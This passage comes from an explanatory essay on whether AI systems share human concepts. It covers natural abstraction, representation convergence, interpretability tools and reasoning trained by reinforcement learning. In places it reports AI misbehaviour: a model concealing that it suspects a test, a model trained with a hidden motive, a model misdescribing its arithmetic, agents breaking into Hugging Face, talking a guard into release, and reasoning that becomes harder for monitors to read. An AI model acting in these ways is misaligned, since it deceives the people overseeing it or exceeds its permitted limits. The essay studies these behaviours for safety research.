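meaning that someone who knows the summary predicts Y about as well as someone who knows everything. Any mind with limited memory gains by finding such a summary. Minsky thought minds would share ideas because few simple ideas are useful. Wentworth's argument adds that the world itself discards most of the detail.

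The argument is weaker when two minds are trying to predict different things. A dog entering a kitchen smells traces of last night's chicken, which hardly affect the air pressure. Its summary of the room is as accurate as a person's but keeps different facts. We should therefore expect minds with similar senses and tasks to form the most similar concepts.

### What Wentworth thinks follows if the hypothesis fails

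In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth tries to trace his disagreements with Yudkowsky to a single source. He compares two people's beliefs to copies of a computer program that differ in one setting. That small difference, which he calls a delta, can change many of the program's outputs. His best guess is that the delta here is Yudkowsky's rejection of natural abstraction, at least for the concepts that matter most. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

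Wentworth first assumes an extreme failure, in which no faithful translation of human concepts would fit inside the AI system. Such a system could not reliably do what people mean, because their words would have no counterpart in it. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would keep whatever matched its own concept of a human, which might be something that took fewer resources to maintain and that no person would recognise as human. Tools for inspecting networks would find rough correlations that broke down in new situations, and better tools would not fix this. Wentworth adds that a system's concepts would become more alien as it became more powerful.

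In that world, he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long. Length matters because somebody has to get all of it right, and ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 possibilities, while a hundred allow about 10³⁰. A long translation also caused the trouble in the SmartVault. If natural abstraction mostly holds, the translations are short, and Wentworth thinks several approaches to safety become possible again.

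Yudkowsky replied that he expected the match to depend on the kind of concept. He expected some noticeable matches in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the largest differences in concepts that refer partly to the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". How easy a proof is to understand depends on who is reading it, so an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He added that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

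In 2022 he had thought that very likely nothing inside GPT-3 would translate well. Martin Randall, a commenter on Wentworth's post, called the differences between that text and the 2024 reply stark, but noted that the earlier one was a self-described rant and the later one part of a conversation. A network with a recognisable concept of a dog counts as evidence against the 2022 wording but not against the 2024 reply.

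The claim about self-referring concepts may not hold for systems trained on human text. Such a system has to predict whether *people* find a proof easy, because that affects which steps an author explains and where students ask for help. The system could have the human concept of ease without applying it to itself. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, made a similar argument about the values people profess but do not live up to. He argued that knowing what people are trying and failing to express helps in predicting them, just as knowing the right answer to a calculation helps in predicting students' mistakes.

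Ebenezer Dukakis, a third commenter, suggested that an AI that really had no notion of what people find easy might be poor at talking a human guard into releasing it, because its arguments could be far too complicated for the guard to follow.

Shared concepts would make an AI easier to instruct, but they would not make it obey. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth mainly disagreed about whether present training methods can reliably direct an AI at anything its builders choose, even when there is a short translation between its concepts and ours. Wentworth doubted that this was their main disagreement, because he does not expect those methods to work reliably either.

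### Measuring whether networks agree

Two networks can store the same information in different numbers, so comparing the numbers directly reveals little. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead compares which things each network represents as similar. Its hypothesis is that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on sentences will converge on the same statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the objects behind them. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows because both come from the same world.

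To measure agreement, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision network and the captions to a language model. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers. For a picture of a lighthouse, the researchers find the k other pictures whose numbers are closest to it, then do the same for its caption among the other captions. If k is 10 and four items are on both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.4. The overall score is the average over all n items,

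m = (1/n) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) and B(i) are the two lists of neighbours for item i.

Language models that predicted text better matched vision networks more closely, and the relationship was nearly linear. Longer, more detailed captions made the match closer. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were more alike, while weak ones differed in many ways.

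Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so each new task rules some out. Larger networks can express more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one. And training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

They also prove that networks would converge in an idealised world. Certain training methods teach a network to place two things close together when they occur together more often than chance, as measured by log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]. Suppose that rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas in 20%, and both in 8%. By chance, they would appear together in only 2% of scenes, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm to base 2 is 2. If every event produces exactly one image and one word, the frequencies are the same in pictures and text, so networks trained on either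 will learn the same value.

Real pictures and sentences do not match so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or whether words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They note that a system built for a single task may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality, a caveat that would apply to the crow-like scientist Christiano imagined. They also suggest that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, so current networks may be more alike than they have to be.

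The agreement that Huh and colleagues found was also small. The highest scores between language and vision were about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 items and lists of ten neighbours, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). The networks therefore agreed far more than they would by chance, but still disagreed about more than eight of every ten neighbours. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

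### How much of the agreement is real

Measures of similarity can rise with the size of the networks even when the networks haven't become more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, larger networks describe each item with more numbers, and long lists of numbers can look related by accident when only a thousand or so items are compared. Second, larger networks tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 possible pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the best accidental match will tend to be higher.

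Their correction shuffles the items, so that the lighthouse picture might go with a caption about cheese, and recalculates the score 200 times or so. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s falls below τ. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.75 with a threshold of 0.70. The corrected scores are 0.20 and about 0.17, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

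Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly lost their upward trend. For one common measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour lists it stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the networks matched more closely on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

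Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because agreement about neighbours is a weaker form of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons like theirs change two things at once. The global measures cover a larger scale than the local ones, but they also depend on exact geometry, while the local ones use only relationships between items. On this view, relationships may converge on a larger scale too, even where distances do not.

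Neither result settles whether the networks' representations mean the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a similar internal structure is not enough to show what a representation is about. The heights of three brothers can have the same proportions as the prices of three houses, and someone who saw only the proportions could not tell whether they came from heights or prices. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

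### Moving a concept from one network to another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow tested more directly how networks use concepts. They took a concept from one network, inserted it into another, and observed what the second network did.

They used a tool called the Jacobian lens. Inside a language model, the state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and a small change to it makes some later words more likely. The lens finds the change that most strongly promotes a given word. If J is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, and u is the list of numbers against which the model scores the word, then the word's direction is

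v = Jᵀu.

A small change δ raises the word's score by about v · δ, so among changes of the same size, one in the direction of v raises the score most.

Every network has its own directions, but two networks might arrange them in the same shape. Murphy and Brostow looked for a single rotation that would map one network's directions onto another's. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it cannot make two different arrangements match. They used 1,446 words to find a rotation, then tested it on other words.

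In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a version of Llama that had learned only from text, rotated it, and added it to the part of a vision-language model that processes a photograph of a dog. The model then identified the dog as an elephant. When the photograph showed two dogs and the researchers applied the change to only one half, the model identified the new object in just that half in 92% of tests across four source models, while the vision-language model's own directions worked every time.

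This is better evidence of shared concepts than a list of neighbours, because the borrowed direction has the right effect in the other model. But the vision-language model had learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers that had never processed text. A language model's directions still pushed these classifiers towards the right category, but only about 23% as strongly as the classifiers' own directions did. Two-thirds of the effect was common to related categories, so much of what carried over was closer to "some kind of bird" than to a particular species.

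The classifiers still learned from 1,000 categories that people had supplied. Vision networks that learn without such labels had internal states similar to those of language models, but the two did not appear to match in this test. Some of the shared structure may therefore come from human categories as well as from the world.

Language models agreed much more closely with one another. Across 23 models from five families, the arrangements of word directions scored 0.78 out of 1 for similarity in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. This measure corrects for the effect of size that Gröger and colleagues described. Within families, agreement rose until the models had about a billion parameters and then levelled off. All these models learned from similar human writing, so their agreement does not show what a network would learn from a different source.

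### Comparing networks with human judgements

Networks could agree with one another and still organise the world differently from people. Psychologists study how people organise it by asking them which of three things is the odd one out. Someone shown a lion, a tiger and a banjo will pick the banjo, but the choice is harder with a lion, a car and a banjo. Psychologists can use thousands of these choices to place the objects on a map where similar ones are close together.

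*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares maps of this kind for 77 models with a human map built from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. The researchers chose 128 objects from the human map and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more like a third. They rotated, shifted and scaled each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, then calculated how much of the human arrangement the fitted map explained.

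The models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, but size had little influence on how closely they matched people. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, matched people significantly better. This training may make a model's concepts more human, but it also makes models better at answering questions in the required form. A model that misunderstands the question will produce a poor map even if its concepts are similar to people's. Since the study compared answers and not internal states, it cannot easily separate the two explanations.

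If people share the one true picture of the world, the small effect of size is some evidence against the idea that larger networks converge on it. Studdiford and colleagues cite a similar result for vision from 2022. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training data and objectives strongly predicted how well a network matched human judgements, while its scale made little difference.

In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They adjusted one vision network to reproduce human odd-one-out choices, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like choices, and trained other networks on those choices. The retrained networks matched new human judgements more closely and did better on several ordinary tests of machine vision, such as recognising objects in unfamiliar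 kinds of image.

Vision networks don't seem to acquire the human arrangement fully by themselves, since they needed this training. But the training succeeded because they already held most of the necessary information, which suggests they were fairly close to it. The human arrangement also helped them recognise objects, so it seems to reflect something about the world as well as about people.

### Patterns that people cannot see

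Some of what networks learn about images has no human counterpart. Slight changes to the pixels of a dog photograph can make a classifier confidently label it a cat, even though the photograph looks the same to people. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example, and many at first regarded the mislabeling as a malfunction.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested another explanation. They altered training pictures until a classifier put each one in a new, randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly the whole collection would look mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures. It classified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, whereas guessing among the ten categories would get 10% right.

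The new network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the faint patterns added to pictures of other things, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. They are useful for recognising cats, yet people don't notice them, which makes them a clear example of alien concepts in a working system.

The result is weaker evidence against natural abstraction than it may seem. Wentworth's summaries consist of information that survives over a distance, but these patterns are so delicate that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse them. A network can also use the faint patterns while recognising ears and whiskers as people do. Developers can train networks to ignore tiny changes, though this usually makes them somewhat less accurate on normal pictures. But the experiment does show that a network can give the human answer without using human concepts.

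### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar order

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a last digit. This method is strange more for its reasoning than for its concepts. Suppose the rough total narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97. Only one of those ten numbers ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The model doesn't need to carry the ten from 6 + 9 because the rough total already includes it.

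If the rough path were slightly off and gave a range from 98 to 107, the same last digit would give 105. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Both answers are off by exactly ten, so a teacher who saw only the answers might not suspect that the methods differed.

Researchers could explain the model's method because it combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Any shopper uses ideas like "ends in 5" and "somewhere around 92", and some people check a bill in much the same way. The intermediate steps would have been much harder to put into words if they had resembled the faint patterns in the cat photographs.

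### Turning internal states into text

Newer tools try to describe a network's internal states in words automatically. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. Researchers take an internal state, which is a list of numbers, from the first copy, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, learns to turn that state into a written explanation. The third, the reconstructor, learns to recreate the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the recreated numbers are close to the real ones.

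When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the line ending in that word. The method also found thoughts that the model did not mention in its answers. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, 16% of the explanations suggested that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In ordinary conversations, fewer than 1% did.

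In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Investigators who had the new tool, but not the data that instilled the motive, identified it in 12–15% of attempts. Those without the tool succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

Explanations can also be false. According to one explanation, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Researchers can check that kind of claim against the text, but they have no similar record of what the model was thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

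A readable explanation is weak evidence of shared concepts by itself, because the verbaliser produces words whatever the internal state contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards only the reconstruction and does not explicitly reward explanations for being understandable or faithful. They still found that explanations became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the text gave clues to it.

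The verbaliser and reconstructor began as copies of the same model, so they may share associations that human readers lack. Similarly, a wine taster's description of a bottle as "leather and wet stone" might be enough for a colleague to find it on a shelf, but would tell someone without their training little about the taste. A translation can be good enough to warn researchers that a model suspects a test and still omit whatever the model represents in its own terms.

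The Jacobian lens has a related limit. It finds directions that promote particular words, so by itself it cannot name a concept that has no word in the vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards parts of the data that give noisy readings. It more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, such as the country it must identify before naming the capital. This improves the lens's readings of concepts that words can express, but does not measure how much of what the model represents falls outside the vocabulary.

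A stronger test is to change the model's internal state as a translation suggests and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Murphy and Brostow's elephant example passes this test. But in 2024 Yudkowsky expected the best match for things like dogs and elephants, because they exist regardless of who is looking at them. Nobody has shown a comparable transfer for a concept that depends on the thinker as much as "easy to understand" does.

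Researchers have meanwhile become less hopeful about explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic used its verbaliser method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but in May 2026 the method was still too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

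Translation is becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This also makes translations harder to check, because researchers have less written reasoning to compare them with.

### Whether strange processing can be reliable

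In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce systems with strange drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful. In his reply to the book, Carlsmith first questions how strange the systems are, then argues that strange systems need not cause a catastrophe.

The book compares AI training to natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes without giving them that goal. Carlsmith answers that natural selection could not have given people the goal of genetic fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, so later training can use those concepts. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. He also warns that researchers are more likely to notice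 and report the parts of a network they can recognise, and this warning applies to much of the evidence for shared concepts.

He then argues that the level of description matters. Human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of habits and brain circuits, and nobody calls people alien for that reason. It is more useful to ask how far a system's overall behaviour departs from what people need, and whether it does so in situations that matter. He makes the same point with his comparison to image classifiers.

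The comparison holds for photographs not chosen to fool the classifier. Suppose it mislabels one in a million possible images. Someone who shows it a thousand at random will probably see no mistakes, but someone who searches ten million for mistakes will find about ten. A powerful AI that searches a vast number of plans for one that fits its own concept of "harmless" is in effect searching for mistakes too, and it may settle on a plan that fits its concept but not the human one. In Wentworth's account of a world without natural abstraction, which he considers unlikely, the translation fails under the same kind of search.

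Carlsmith largely accepts this for systems that pursue some long-term outcome as hard as they can, and recommends not building them. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions, because a refusal only has to be right in the situations that actually arise. He acknowledges that his reply leaves one difficulty open. A system that also pursues some outcome may look for an action that achieves it without matching anything the system has learned to refuse, and the stranger its concepts are, the harder it is for people to predict that action.

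## 2024 to 2026: reasoning trained by results

Neural networks learn many human concepts from human text. From 2024, developers also trained them much more with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems built this way. Until 2024, rewards came mainly from human preferences, which are slow to collect, whereas a program can check sums or test code millions of times without human help.

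### One round of training

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had finished pretraining and skipped the usual next step, which is to show the model worked solutions. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions, with an instruction to reason first and then answer, and to mark off the two parts with tags.
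2. It wrote 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program gave each attempt credit for a correct final answer and for using the tags. It ignored what the reasoning said.
4. The program compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
5. Gradient descent made the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

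A = (r − average r) ÷ (standard deviation of r),

where r is an attempt's reward and A, its "advantage", sets how strongly training reinforces it. Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and four reach the right answer. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, so rare successes count for more.

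Suppose one of the four right attempts follows a textbook, another takes a shortcut no teacher has seen, and a third makes two mistakes that cancel out. All three get +1.73, so the score doesn't favour steps a person would take, or even valid steps.

The method includes a small penalty that discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. At first, the reference is the model that learned from human text, but DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version every 400 rounds. The penalty therefore slows any drift away from human writing but doesn't stop it.

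Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had hoped that training without human examples would let the model explore "non-human-like reasoning pathways". But much of what emerged looks familiar. The model wrote longer solutions, tried alternatives and went back over its work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one solution, it stopped partway through the algebra and wrote that it had reached an "aha moment".

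### The prediction of non-human thought

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect much stranger results in the long run. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has almost used up what it can learn from human data, which cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Human judges who score a system's plans in advance also limit it, because they will mark down good plans whose merits they do not see. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn instead from what happens, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

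They apply the same argument to thinking. A model that writes notes to itself can in principle carry out any computation, but they consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for this. A system that learns how to think from experience might find a better one. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more. They write that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They accept that moving away from human thought may make AI harder to interpret.

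To show why experience matters, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" imagines AI systems trained on the thought of earlier periods. One trained 5,000 years ago might explain a falling rock by its spirit, and one trained 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Neither could get further without testing its ideas against the world. This argument is convincing, but people made each of these advances themselves, and schools now teach the results. This history is a reason to expect AI to go beyond what people currently think, but much less of a reason to expect it to have ideas that people could not learn.

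DeepSeek-R1-Zero only partly tests the prediction, because it began with pretraining. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a purer test. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company uses reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data.

### The case for selection

On the opposing view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its best existing habits more often. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a difficult proof. He puts the probability at 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on preferences, and 30% after training on checkable problems. The total improvement is about 164 bits, or doublings of the probability, and 156 of these (95%) come from pretraining.

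Most of those 156 bits go towards producing readable mathematics of any kind instead of random characters, so a bad proof needs nearly all of them too. The calculation shows that pretraining accounts for most of the bits, but it cannot show whether the last eight contain a new idea. Byrnes adds that the pattern may not last if developers use much more reinforcement learning.

Experiments can address the question more directly by giving the original model, usually called the base model, many tries at the same problem. If it finds the answer eventually, reinforcement learning did not have to create the ability. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters:

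| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one try | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models retrained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and visual problems than their base models when each had one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its retrained version when each had 128 tries. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the retrained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

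A model with many tries can guess the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too, and on that measure the retrained models did better than the base models however many tries they had. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Luck also can't explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. It probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

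Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the retrained model's choice of token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the retrained model's 19.3%. Starting the base model's solutions with the single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. Without that prompt, the base model often started calculating at once, and perhaps "Alright" tends to introduce less hurried writing.

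So the base model could already write 96% of a better solution, but the other 4% still matter because a few choices can determine the outcome. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the solutions. Inserting words like "Wait" by a simple rule, at fixed points, did not bring the same benefit.

*Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model to reason both forwards and backwards, each of which suits a different type of problem. At first the model chose between them at random and got about 80% of answers right. Reinforcement learning improved its choices but did not give it a third method.

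### Building something new

All these tests are limited because nobody knows exactly what a language model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a network only on letter puzzles they had invented. The network had to reduce a long string to a single letter by applying rules. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another might allow "bc" to become "a". The reward depended only on whether the network ended with the right letter in the right format.

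The researchers made the harder puzzles too long to finish one rule at a time within the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such puzzles within 16 tries because it had learned to merge steps. For example, the rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", and the network began to go directly from "bae" to "a". These merged steps started to spread about 5,000 rounds into training and outnumbered the original rules by about round 12,500.

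A comparison method that copied only the network's successful attempts improved faster at first, then levelled off. It copied everything in those attempts, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that were more common in them than in successful ones.

The main result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. Other experiments also found new combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model learned to combine given numbers to reach a target, then solved problems whose solutions had a structure that was absent from its training.

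Yue and colleagues saw selection where these researchers saw something new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the difference depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but almost never combines them, training may teach it a combination it could not produce before. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs other training first.

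When all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Qu found small models that carried out each step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start improving.

The length of training also affects what a model learns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run mainly taught a model to present its answers properly. A further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, apparently through better reasoning. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models made little progress on some programming tasks for a long time, then suddenly settled on strategies the original model lacked. A short experiment would have missed these and shown only selection among existing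 strategies.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce new abilities, but in these experiments it built them from parts that earlier training had supplied. This makes the abilities less alien than they might seem, since anyone who knows the rules of the letter puzzles can work out why "bae" may become "a". But a shortcut that replaced 500 steps would be much harder to follow, especially if the model never wrote the steps out. These experiments also used fairly small models, so we can't tell from them how far the process has gone in the systems that now prove famous conjectures.

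### Reasoning that is hard to read

If training ignores how the reasoning is written, the text can drift away from ordinary language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To prevent this in the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well at mathematics and did slightly worse at programming.

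If mixing languages had let the model reason in ways that one language could not express, preventing the mixing should have lowered its performance a lot. The small drop suggests that most of the mixing was a habit that nothing had discouraged.

DeepSeek-R1 also learned from several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, give the scores at each stage:

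| Test | R1-Zero | After the human-style examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |

On two of these tests, the less readable model remained ahead of the final model, but this may have little to do with the final model's human-style reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the first drop to the small number of examples, and the final model also had to learn to write well, follow instructions and satisfy users.

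Models other than DeepSeek's also mix languages when they reason. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) identified the language of each line in the reasoning of twelve models, then calculated the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each language's share of the lines. The entropy is 0 for reasoning in one language and 1.49 bits for reasoning that is half English, 30% Chinese and 20% French. The models generally mixed languages more on harder problems. This is weak evidence of alien thought, because bilingual people also switch languages and each line was still in a human language.

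*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how readable a stronger model's reasoning was by giving part of it to weaker models and measuring how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the reasoning of the best-performing models and of the most concise ones helped the weaker models least.

Either an alien method or an expert's habit of leaving things out could produce this result. A professor's notes to herself may be useless to a first-year student even if the two share all their basic concepts. One way to tell the difference is to ask the professor to fill in the gaps. If the student can follow the expanded notes, the originals were only missing steps, but if she still can't, the professor may be using ideas the student lacks.

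Readable reasoning doesn't prove that a model thinks as humans do, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, but it had actually used a different method. A model could likewise write a conventional argument while reaching its answer another way.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

The most prominent recent argument that AI is alien comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of a simple optimisation step repeated using vast computing power, and compares studying its inner workings to neuroscience.

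Part of the essay reports what OpenAI has observed. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, as one would expect if training needs a score. OpenAI's evaluations also indicate that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable way to find out what the model is doing.

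Pachocki gives three causes for this decline. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise much of that communication. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining has also made them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". The essay gives no figures, but Jack Lindsey at Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2.

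OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. This policy also removes a pressure that could have kept the text readable.

Other claims in the essay are inferences. Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process" than human intelligence, so people cannot assume that it follows human principles or generalises from them as a person would. That caution is right, because any similarity has to be tested. But a different process can still produce the same result. Diamonds grown in a laboratory in weeks, for example, have the same crystal structure as diamonds that formed underground over vast periods.

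He gives one example of uneven generalisation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they followed their training not to manipulate people but took other actions that went against its spirit. The example shows that the training did not carry over fully. Since people also keep some rules while breaking others, it does not show that the training failed in an inhuman way.

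Pachocki also writes that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", mainly referring to its different mix of abilities. An AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. The more things it surpasses them at, the harder it is to say how capable it is overall. An AI could have an unusual mix of abilities without having alien concepts, and the essay presents no evidence about AI concepts.

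Pachocki says little in the essay about how much human text shapes these systems, although he grants that they can simulate facets of human behaviour. He discusses efforts to build good values on what a model learned in pretraining, and warns that enough training towards very hard objectives can change that reasoning to suit the goal. If the same applies to ways of thinking, the small experiments on selection may reflect an early stage, and models will depend less on human patterns as developers add more reinforcement learning.

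Written reasoning is the natural place to look for such a change, but it is becoming less informative as the question becomes more pressing. A model that solves a problem without writing out any steps may be using a strange method, or it may be using an ordinary one silently, as people do in mental arithmetic.

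## 2025 and 2026: measured ability profiles

Researchers can measure what a system does well and badly even when nobody can follow its reasoning. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, AI systems had different strengths and weaknesses from humans. But some of the gaps closed within months, so it is hard to tell which differences will last.

### Scoring models on human intelligence tests

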